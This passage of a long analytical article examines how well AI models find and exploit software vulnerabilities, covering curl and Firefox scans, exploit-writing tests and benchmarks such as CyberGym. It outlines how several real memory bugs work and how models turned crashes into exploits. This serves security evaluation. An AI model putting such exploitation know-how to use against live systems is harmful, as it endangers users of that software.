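5. libcurl treats that data as a handle and calls a function whose address the server has now chosen.

libcurl also sends the server information about its memory addresses along the way, which the attacker needs to get past a standard defence. A successful attack is still very difficult. The upload must be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only around 23 bytes for the payload, and the memory layout differs between systems. The curl team thinks a crash is the most likely outcome, so it rated the bug high instead of critical.

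In the October release, AISLE found three-quarters of the vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's scanner found the most severe one. Which tool did better depends on whether one judges by number or severity. Stenberg does not know exactly which model the scanner uses, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos Preview. It does show that Anthropic's tools could find a serious bug in curl four months after the near-empty scan.

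Curl joined the scanner's regular programme at the end of October. The first automated email arrived on 5 November and listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and rated them all low. Of the other 40, 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

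Stenberg found the reports accurate but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Many came with a working demonstration of the problem, but they tended to describe situations no user had ever run into. He suggested curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

By then, his count of vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 had reached 81. About 18 of those came out before the May scan, so curl confirmed more than 60 in the six months after it began. Stenberg had not expected so many. In April he forecast close to 50 for the whole year, according to daily.dev's summary *High-Quality Chaos*. He raised the forecast to at least 60 in late May and to more than 70 by mid-June.

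### Old bugs and new ones

Some of those 60 or more vulnerabilities may have entered the code after the scan, in which case Mythos Preview could not have found them. Curl merged 525 changes for version 8.22.0 alone. Its advisories normally state which version and which change introduced a flaw, so readers can separate old bugs from new ones. Stenberg tracks their average age but does not break down the 81.

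*[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* proposes using the age of newly reported vulnerabilities to tell when the flood of reports is nearing its end. If searchers exhaust the old bugs, they will mostly find recent ones, and the median age should fall sharply. That had not happened by June, when the median was still over six years and the average over eight, although the median had dropped with the latest release. If the post's graph covers all of curl's published vulnerabilities, the drop suggests most of the June batch was younger than the earlier median.

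The individual advisories show a similar mix of old and new bugs. The certificate bug was over 25 years old. curl's *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026) describes a memory bug in HTTP/2 server push that dated from version 7.44.0, in 2015, and went unreported until August 2026. curl's *UAF after pause in socket callback* (2026) describes a bug introduced in version 8.13.0, in spring 2025.

Even that newer bug was already in the code when AISLE and ZeroPath scanned curl in autumn 2025. So was a bug in the code for SASL, a login protocol, that could make curl free the same memory twice and had been there since version 8.15.0, from July 2025. Both bugs were too new to have been through decades of human review, but the first wave of AI scans and the Mythos Preview scan missed them.

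The June vulnerabilities were all in a release that predated the scan, so none of them came from newer code. Some of the 24 fixed in October could have. Stenberg does not say when the most serious of those was introduced, so it is unclear whether it was in the code Mythos Preview scanned in May.

### A higher bar for low severity

Comparing these scans by the share of findings that curl accepted as vulnerabilities is tempting, but the numbers measure different things.

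| Findings | Number | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Genuine bugs of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 | Not stated | About 15% |
| Mythos Preview's claimed vulnerabilities, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 (5%) | Not stated |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 28 (97%) |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |

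Part of the difference is that the figure of five for Mythos Preview covers only the findings it labelled as vulnerabilities. If all 35 findings in its report are counted, its rate falls from 20% to 3%.

By November, curl had also begun to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and it now more often treats problems that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely" as ordinary bugs. Stenberg says this is because the maintainers were overwhelmed and AI tools kept finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use. The project cannot dismiss every low-severity report, because someone else could use the CVE programme's appeals process to register a vulnerability that curl had refused.

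This change matters a lot for curl because nearly all of its vulnerabilities are near that boundary. All six of AISLE's August vulnerabilities were low severity, as was the one from Mythos Preview in May. Some of them might have counted only as bugs under the November standard, so a tool could keep finding the same kind of flaw and still appear to get worse.

The daily.dev summary gives a confirmation rate of 15% to 16% for reports in spring 2026, compared with 11% (five of 45 findings) for the OSS Scanner in November. The scanner's rate would have been 15.6% if the maintainers had classified two more findings as vulnerabilities. The gap could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for five out of 45 is about 4% to 24%.

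A larger gap is harder to explain by the new standard alone. Stenberg says that about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Some of this difference must be because the scanner labels too many bugs as vulnerabilities, as he says, and some because the standard is stricter. To separate the two effects, someone would have to regrade a sample of older reports by the new standard, ideally without knowing which tool had found them.

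The boundary between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug was never precise. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then deciding the same afternoon that it was just a bug. Severity ratings also differ. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the SASL bug in *CVE-2026-8925* (2026) with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical, while curl rates it medium. Curl does not issue such scores for its own vulnerabilities, so anyone who compares tools by severity must first decide whose ratings to use.

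The share of reports that describe any genuine bug is a steadier measure, because raising the bar for low severity only moves findings from one genuine category to another. On curl, that share rose from about 15% in autumn 2025 to over 90% a year later. Better filtering could account for much of the rise, since a tool that withholds its doubtful findings becomes more precise without finding anything new. Even so, the greater precision is a considerable improvement for maintainers, who have to read every report.

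## Firefox, searched by successive Claude models

Between January and April 2026, two Claude models found roughly 300 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes decades of fuzzing, static analysis and regular security review. Anthropic chose Firefox because it had been tested so thoroughly, and Ben Asher and colleagues call it one of the best-tested open-source projects in the world. Either the remaining bugs were hard to find and the models must be very capable, or decades of audits had left many bugs that a good searcher could find.

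### Two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first collected old Firefox vulnerabilities and found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of them. To rule out the possibility that the model was remembering these bugs, the team then asked it to look for new ones in the current version.

The Hacker News (2026) dates the search to two weeks in January. The search began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages and can be studied separately from the rest of the browser. Within twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. By the time Anthropic's staff had checked and filed that report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send its findings in bulk without checking each one.

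The search eventually covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, seven moderate and one low. It fixed them in Firefox 148, which SC Media dates to 24 February.

The other 90 were ordinary bugs. Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 as true positives, which is correct if any genuine bug counts, but precision was 20% if only vulnerabilities count. The curl results show a similar gap between the two measures.

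According to Mozilla, some of the less serious findings were assertion failures, in which a program's internal checks stop it, and these were like the bugs fuzzers usually find. So years of fuzzing had missed some bugs of the kind it is suited to finding. The model also found kinds of logic error that Mozilla's fuzzers had never found.

### 271 vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview

Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Mozilla's fuller account in May, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and breaks down all the security bugs Mozilla fixed in April.

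| How the bugs fixed in April 2026 came to light | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. The monthly number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and then to 423.

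These figures count individual bugs. In the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself into a few large entries. Three such entries for Firefox 150 contain 316 bugs, including some that fuzzing or other models found. However, each of the 22 vulnerabilities from the Opus 4.6 search got its own entry. Anthropic says the 22 were more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025, but Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 fixes in most of those months. This is probably because Anthropic was counting catalogue entries.

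Mozilla also uses a broad definition of a vulnerability. It rates a bug high-severity if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and moderate if the victim must also do something unusual. A low rating can mean a harmless crash, so some of the 11 low-severity bugs may not break any security guarantee. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check its ratings. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an access outside a buffer, the team assumes someone could exploit it with enough effort.

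This is a sensible rule for a maintainer, because fixing a bug is often quicker than proving it harmless. But one of the 180 high-severity bugs would not normally be enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in its own sandboxed process and an attacker needs several bugs in a row. Many of the published reports concern the later steps of such an attack. They assume that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process, which Mozilla lets the model simulate by changing the source code that runs there.

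### Bugs an elite researcher could have found

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's April announcement that his team had seen no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". He added that the team had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview can't.

"Challenging to find" is compatible with the first statement, since a bug that takes an elite researcher to find is hard by most standards. "Almost by definition" is harder to defend. Holley says bugs last because fuzzers cover some parts of the code poorly, and reading the code works but takes a lot of time from a small number of experts. If so, many of the bugs survived because nobody had looked closely enough, and they could be of any difficulty.

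Mozilla published twelve of the bug reports, a selection it calls somewhat arbitrary, and did not specify which model found which bug. The bugs seem to vary in difficulty. One needs only a very small test page, which adds more than 65,535 rows to a table and overflows a 16-bit field. Fuzzers missed it for years, probably for much the same reason that they missed the FFmpeg bug. Another, 15 years old, requires the attacker to combine a recursion limit, properties added by a script and the browser's clean-up of unused memory, which are in distant parts of the code.

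A third bug had been present for 20 years in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. Looking up a key could trigger a second lookup that moved a table to new memory while the first lookup still held a pointer to the old location. Experienced C++ programmers know this mistake well. Mozilla fixed several high-severity bugs in the XSLT code, which suggests that few people had read it closely.

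Holley's judgement has the benefit of hindsight, because his team saw each bug in a finished report with a test case, and following such a report is far easier than finding the bug. Nobody gave elite researchers the same files and a deadline for comparison. I still would not dismiss his judgement, because Mozilla's engineers have spent years examining the work of top researchers and don't work for the company that sells Claude.

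The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* draws the natural conclusion that the bugs were not exotic and that no human team could have found so many so fast. Nobody has tested the claim about speed either, but it is plausible because Mozilla's methods and outside reporters together had produced 20 to 30 fixes a month.

### What changed besides the model

Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found. The ratio is about the same for high-severity bugs alone (180 to 14), so looser grading does not explain the gap. But the two searches differed in much more than the model.

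| | Opus 4.6 search | Mythos Preview search |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Effort | Two weeks, search cost not stated | Time and cost not stated |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's, with automatic checks | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing systems |
| Code searched | JavaScript engine, then other areas | Files and functions chosen by staff and automated signals |
| Earlier AI searches | Small trials by Mozilla | Opus 4.6 searches by Anthropic and Mozilla |

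After fixing Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla's engineers built their own scaffold and used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox. They watched the model work, adjusted the prompts, and then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. They also added steps to remove duplicates and sort the reports, with feedback from the people fixing the bugs. When Mythos Preview arrived, they could put it straight into this working pipeline. Mozilla credits its progress to both better models and better techniques for using them, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

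The earlier searches had also removed some of the easier bugs, which should have made Mythos Preview's task harder, though probably only a little. If nearly all of the 271 vulnerabilities were already in the code in January, Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities present then.

In the April figures for Mozilla's own pipeline, Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of the bugs fixed and all other models for about 37. The comparison is rough because Mozilla does not report how long it ran each model, and a bug that several models could find is credited to whichever found it first. Mozilla's engineers, who have used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, say that a newer model improves every stage, from finding bugs to demonstrating and explaining them. Mythos Preview is therefore very likely better at finding bugs, though perhaps by much less than a factor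 of twelve.

### Why Firefox yielded more than curl

Firefox is much larger than curl and may have had no more vulnerabilities per line. The May scan of curl covered 178,000 lines, and curl's maintainers confirmed more than 60 vulnerabilities over the next six months, or about one per 3,000 lines. At that rate, about 1.3 million lines of code would contain the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. The 6,000 files that Opus 4.6 scanned would total that many lines if they averaged only 210 each, and Firefox has other code too.

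But size does not explain why Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and only one in curl. At curl's rate of one per 178,000 lines, 271 vulnerabilities would take 48 million lines of code, or an average of 8,000 in each of those 6,000 files. Mozilla's broader definition of a vulnerability accounts for some of the difference. Mozilla also had a pipeline tuned to its own code, while an outsider scanned curl once with an unknown amount of effort.

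Firefox probably changes faster too, so developers have more chances to introduce bugs after an audit. Curl merged 525 changes of all kinds in the ten weeks before version 8.22.0. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, with code from over 100 people, on top of its ordinary development. April was exceptional, so this comparison is rough. New code also cannot explain the bugs that are 15 or 20 years old.

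Firefox also exposes more to attackers than curl does. Any web page can run its own code in the browser, and several of the published bugs depend on scripts that control exactly when the browser frees memory or handles an event. The boundary between the sandboxed processes and the rest of the browser is another source of vulnerabilities, and curl has no such boundary.

Firefox's defences do block some attacks. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing them in the privileged process. According to its logs, the models repeatedly tried to alter prototypes and failed. Because the system had been hardened against this attack as well as audited, their failure to find bugs this way reflects a successful defence more than a weakness in the models.

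The most important difference from curl may be which methods had already been used to search the code. Three AI tools had been used on curl for months before Mythos Preview. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk Firefox code, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. Until January 2026, therefore, Firefox had been heavily audited with fuzzers and by people, but barely with language models. Some of the models' success may come from being a new search method, as in the worked example with two methods. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and predicted a substantial backlog of newly discoverable bugs in widely used software.

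### Exploits for a fixed set of bugs

Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison on Firefox, but it tested exploiting bugs rather than finding them. In the first version, the team gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had reported to Mozilla and asked for an exploit that could read a secret file and write a copy elsewhere. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports around 350 attempts, with varied hints about where to look. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, while five other Claude models produced none.

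One of the two exploits shows how much help the model received. Firefox can run compiled WebAssembly modules, which pass functions to each other, and it normally checks that their data types match. A shortcut for certain wrapped functions skipped this check, so one module could pass an ordinary number that another treated as a memory address. Opus 4.6 started from a crash that already did this with the number 4. The model adapted it to read and write memory at addresses of its choice, then used that access to take control of the program. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that this bug was easier to exploit than most because it needed no elaborate arrangement of memory.

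Anthropic then turned the exercise into a standard test. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, the model being tested receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147. It gets five attempts starting from each category, 250 in total. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and achieved partial success in 29 further attempts by gaining control of the processor's registers. These results probably come from the 250 attempts, which would mean it produced a working exploit 72% of the time.

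The often-quoted comparison of two exploits with 181 therefore mixes two versions of the test. This hardly affects the conclusion, since Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the standard version and Mythos Preview did much better. Almost all of the successful attempts used the same two bugs, which is a bigger qualification. Across this test and a variant without those two bugs, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better in the variant. Anthropic guesses that it had been wasting its attempts on the two most promising bugs, which it could recognise but not exploit.

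The environment was also much easier to attack than a real browser. It contained only Firefox's JavaScript engine in a stripped-down program, without the browser's sandbox or other defences. In a real browser, an attacker who exploited the engine would still need to escape the sandbox to take over a user's computer.

The test avoids the main problems with comparing the two searches, because every model gets the same bugs and an automatic check decides whether it has succeeded. But the model is given the crashes and has to choose a promising one to build on, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 4.6 had found all of these crashes but could exploit almost none of them, so a model can be much better at one skill than the other. How often people had audited Firefox also doesn't affect the test, because the bugs were already known.

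Anthropic still uses the test for newer models. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Results on Firefox 147 may become harder to interpret, because Anthropic published a detailed explanation of one exploit in March and later models may have been trained on it.

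## Tests built from known and planted bugs

An examiner can measure a model's recall on code whose bugs are known in advance, but not on the current version of Firefox or curl. The examiner can use a version from before a fix or plant new bugs, and can test every model on the same ones. However, a model may have read about the known bugs during training, and they may differ from bugs that survive in audited code.

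### Reproducing a described bug

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the largest early test of this kind. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including curl, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. The vulnerabilities all came from OSS-Fuzz and became public between January 2017 and April 2025.

For each vulnerability, the model gets the source code from just before the fix, a running copy of the program and a short description of the bug. Another language model wrote the descriptions from the notes that developers attached to their fixes. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words. One description names the faulty function and explains that one part of the input file must be shorter than five bytes. The model must then write an input that triggers the bug, and it can test its attempts on the program.

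To pass the automatic check, an input must set off AddressSanitizer or a similar tool in the old version of the program but not in the repaired version. An input that triggers a different bug will usually fail, because the fix leaves that bug in place.

In the first tests, Claude Sonnet 4, running in a general-purpose scaffold, reproduced 17.9% of the vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a random subset of 300 when it could reason at length. *CyberGym*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The security company TrendAI reports that by August 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5%. The first tests stopped each model after 100 steps and cost about $2 per bug, so larger budgets may explain part of the rise.

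The last two scores differ by about ten bugs out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Neither is clearly better than Mythos Preview's score, so progress on this benchmark seems to have stalled just below 85%. Faulty tasks could explain a little of that, since people who checked 300 of them found that about 4% of the descriptions were not informative enough.

TrendAI claims that its own system scores about 97% on CyberGym, more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits the software around the model and says that about 30% of the system's successful inputs needed no language model. TrendAI is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because fuzzers originally found every bug in CyberGym. If it is right, a high score no longer requires a capable model.

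Reproducing a described bug is a much narrower skill than discovering one. The description gives the model the bug's rough location and the kind of mistake to look for, so the model doesn't have to rule out thousands of safe functions, which was the hard part when researchers reran the search for the FreeBSD bug. It still has to construct an input that reaches the faulty line with the program in the right state, which can be difficult. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 reproduced only about 10% of the bugs whose known trigger was longer than 100 bytes, and such bugs make up two-thirds of the benchmark.

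When Wang and colleagues removed the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9.4% to 3.5%. The lower figure understates the model's ability to discover bugs, because finding a bug other than the intended one counted as a failure.

Some attempts that counted as failures in the main test had found previously unknown bugs. The models wrote 759 inputs that crashed the repaired programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. These 35 came from nine distinct zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Other failed attempts showed that 18 of the original fixes were incomplete.

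The team then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for any bug in the current versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22. Both models found four of the same ones, so this search added 25 to the nine from the benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5 also did better on CyberGym and conclude that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but two models are too few to establish that.

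GPT-4.1's seven zero-days matter more for the argument about audited code. The model found them in projects under continuous fuzzing, though it could reproduce fewer than one in ten of the bugs described to it. Even a weak model can evidently find a few zero-days when it searches hundreds of fuzzed programs.

### Finding a bug without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, makes discovery part of the test. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the typical project has about 613,000 lines of code. The model receives the code but no description of the vulnerability. It must find a bug, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code without breaking the project's own tests. It has 90 minutes and $10 for each task.

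In a separate, easier version, the model receives an input that triggers the bug and only has to repair it.

| Model | Repaired the bug when given the crash | Found and repaired any bug | Found and repaired the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

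All the models are good at repairing a bug once they have a crash to work from, so the main obstacle is finding the bug. The ranking depends on the budget. Opus 4.6 costs more per token than the others and comes last under the $10 limit, but without the limit it has the best score for the intended bug. The other two models were run only with the limit, so it is unclear which of the three is best without it.

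Only a third of GPT-5.4's successes involved the bug the examiners had listed. Most of the rest involved other bugs in the same code, which is unsurprising because an old version of a program contains many bugs that developers fixed later. So even in a test built from known bugs, the examiners know only some of the bugs. The 22.2% figure is recall for one listed bug per task. It is probably too low, because a model can pass by repairing a different bug and stop before finding the listed one. Shi and colleagues suggest asking models to find as many bugs as possible.

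A benchmark is saturated when it is too easy to separate the best models. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks they had been using. That is true of *Cybench*, a set of hacking puzzles by Andy Zhang and colleagues (2024), where Opus 4.6 had already solved every puzzle Anthropic gave it. But CyberGym has the same sort of bugs as CyberGym-E2E, where scores are still well below the maximum, at least for models up to GPT-5.4. CyberGym was easy because it gave models descriptions of the bugs. Anthropic could have made its test harder by withholding the descriptions, and it could still have counted the bugs that models missed.

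### The AI Cyber Challenge

Planting bugs gives the examiner more control over what a model has to find. The largest experiment of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the competition using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

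DARPA says it planted 70 vulnerabilities, of which the teams found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). Its announcement of the results instead gives 86% and 68%, which are the same counts divided by 63, the number of planted vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues count in the scored projects. The other seven were probably in the five projects that the organisers excluded from scoring. Both sets of percentages pool the results of seven systems, so the recall of any single system may have been much lower.

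The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports 18 of these, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and says the teams supplied 11 patches. The software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such bugs, 12 of them patched.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the often-repeated figure of $152 per task as the cost per successful task, where a task could be demonstrating a bug, patching it, judging a report from another tool, or linking several of these together. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,400 successes at $152 each, so the count must include many submissions about the same bugs. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real bugs gives about $5,000 per bug. This is a better estimate of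 the cost of the whole exercise, but it is too high for a single system because seven teams were paying to search the same code.

With a known list of bugs, examiners can also investigate why a system missed one, and in this case the reason was often mundane. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down two of the leading systems. Another team's system stopped working after its main scheduler ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to this kind of reliability, and conclude that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run without breaking down. A missed bug can therefore be better evidence about the scaffold than about the model, even when the examiner knows exactly where the bug is.

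### Do planted bugs resemble the ones that survive?

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of the planted bugs by hand and modelled them on past vulnerabilities. To see how many an ordinary fuzzer could find, Zhang and colleagues ran one for up to six hours on each relevant part of the code and repeated this three times. It found 34 of the 63 scored bugs.

| Language | Planted bugs | Found by ordinary fuzzing |
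|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Java | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| Total | 63 | 34 (54%) |

Continuous fuzzing would normally have removed bugs like these 34 from audited code. The organisers deliberately made some of them easy to find, to test patching and the ability to recognise duplicate reports. Five were almost identical mistakes in a single function. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and the teams only had to delete them.

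The AI systems found 22 of the 29 bugs that the fuzzer missed, which is much better evidence of what language models add. But 15 of those 22 were in challenges where the systems also received a recent change to the code and could limit their search to it, because any planted bug had to be there. The changes that contained bugs were between 163 and about 1,400 lines long. Checking a change of that size is a realistic job for a security tool, but it is much easier than searching a whole program.

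LAVA, a tool that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues presented in 2016, automatically plants bugs for testing fuzzers. It looks for bytes of input that the program reads but hardly uses, and adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular number. This produces thousands of bugs with little effort, each with an input that triggers it. However, the bugs are much alike, and within about three years, fuzzers designed to get past such comparisons could find essentially all the bugs in LAVA's best-known test set. A perfect score on that set was then no longer good evidence that a fuzzer could find other kinds of bug.

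In Magma, published in 2020, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer used real bugs instead. They took more than a hundred bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into newer versions of the same programs. These bugs are more natural than LAVA's, but all of them had been found before. Magma also separately records whether a fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug, so a researcher can see where a search failed.

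The same is true of CyberGym, which selects the opposite kind of bug from the one that matters to the argument about audited code. Fuzzers found CyberGym's bugs, whereas the FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs are interesting because fuzzers missed them. CyberGym's bugs are not necessarily trivial, since Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a vulnerability in an OSS-Fuzz project. But none of these tests contains a sample of the bugs that every earlier method has missed, and it is hard to see how one could, since someone has to find a bug before it can be included.

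### Tests that rank the models differently

CyberGym puts the leading models almost level with each other. Other tests separate them, but disagree about the order.

ExploitBench gives models 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far each model gets in turning them into attacks. A Mythos model took full control in 16 to 18 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in one or two. Like the Firefox exploit test, ExploitBench provides strong evidence about how well models write exploits but little about how well they find bugs.

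XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared Mythos with GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites. When both had to work from the source code without probing the live site, Mythos did substantially better. XBOW called Mythos "a major advance", especially when source code is available, but added that GPT-5.5 costs much less to run and is probably the better choice for most purposes. XBOW's test comes closer than ExploitBench to measuring the ability Anthropic claims for Mythos, although websites are a very different target from an operating system written in C.

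Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports the opposite result for access-control flaws that let one user open another user's records, for example by changing a number in a web address. AddressSanitizer doesn't help find them because they are logic bugs. Human reviewers judged 144 of 275 possible flaws in four codebases to be real, and Mythos found 20 of those 144. Among the 17 configurations without Semgrep's own tooling, Mythos ranked 15th for recall and fifth for precision.

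| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Semgrep acknowledges that this comparison is uneven. It could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, while the other models received a standard prompt. That product looks for many kinds of vulnerability, so it may have spent much of its effort on flaws the test did not count. Semgrep also used a language model to decide whether Mythos's reports matched the known flaws, but used a fixed matching rule for the other models. It says the choice of rule changed its results enough that it is rerunning the tests.

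The exact rank deserves little weight in any case. The gap between Mythos and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Semgrep presents as beating it, is about three flaws out of 144. Some of the other models' percentages, such as 14.3%, do not correspond to any whole number out of 144, so they may be averages over several runs or come from a slightly different list. The gap to Opus 5 is too large to explain in this way, but the difference in scaffolds could explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models in the table. (Semgrep sells a scaffold of its own, and calls the scaffold a bigger lever than the model.)

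Semgrep's result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos is bad at finding access-control flaws, but better evidence that success with memory bugs in C does not imply success with every kind of vulnerability. Anthropic's best-known examples are nearly all memory bugs, and a ranking based on them might not hold for flaws that no tool can check.

### Memory and similar bugs

Anthropic's second reason for preferring zero-days is that a model may have memorised known bugs. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities. In a few cases, the model referred to walkthroughs that had already been published.

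The usual way to check for memorisation is to compare a model's success on bugs made public before and after its training cutoff. If the model relies on memory, it should do worse on the later bugs.

| Test and model | Success on earlier bugs | Success on later bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
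| CyberGym, o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 with a $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 with a $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and both teams conclude that memorisation has little effect. That looks right for most of the models. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each did about 40% worse on the later bugs, and the samples are too small to rule out a real drop of that size. GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded in only eight of 142 attempts on the later bugs. Even a real drop would not prove memorisation, because the later bugs might be harder.

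The check also no longer works for newer models on CyberGym. All of its bugs were public by April 2025, and Shi and colleagues date the end of Opus 4.5's training data to May 2025. CyberGym therefore has no later bugs to compare for that model or any with more recent training data. This means the check can't test whether memorisation contributed to the rise from 51% to about 84%, which could still be entirely genuine. CyberGym-E2E can avoid the problem for longer because its process for adding new vulnerabilities is largely automatic, but somebody has to keep adding them.

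Carlini and colleagues regard zero-days as a complete solution. They argue that since nobody had reported the bug, the model cannot have seen it in training, and its discovery "must be genuine". This rules out copying a published answer to that exact bug, provided nobody had described it publicly without the maintainers noticing, but the model could still have found the bug because its training data contained the same mistake elsewhere.

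Programmers copy code between projects and repeat each other's errors, so a new bug can closely resemble one that is already public, as the FreeBSD bug resembled one in MIT's code. Nobody has shown that Claude remembered MIT's fix, but the FreeBSD bug being a zero-day doesn't rule it out.

A model's training data can also help it find planted bugs. The AI Cyber Challenge used new bugs to keep the answers out of the models' training data, but based most of them on old ones. A model might also have learned the original program well enough to detect the change, which would make a planted bug easier to find than a natural one.

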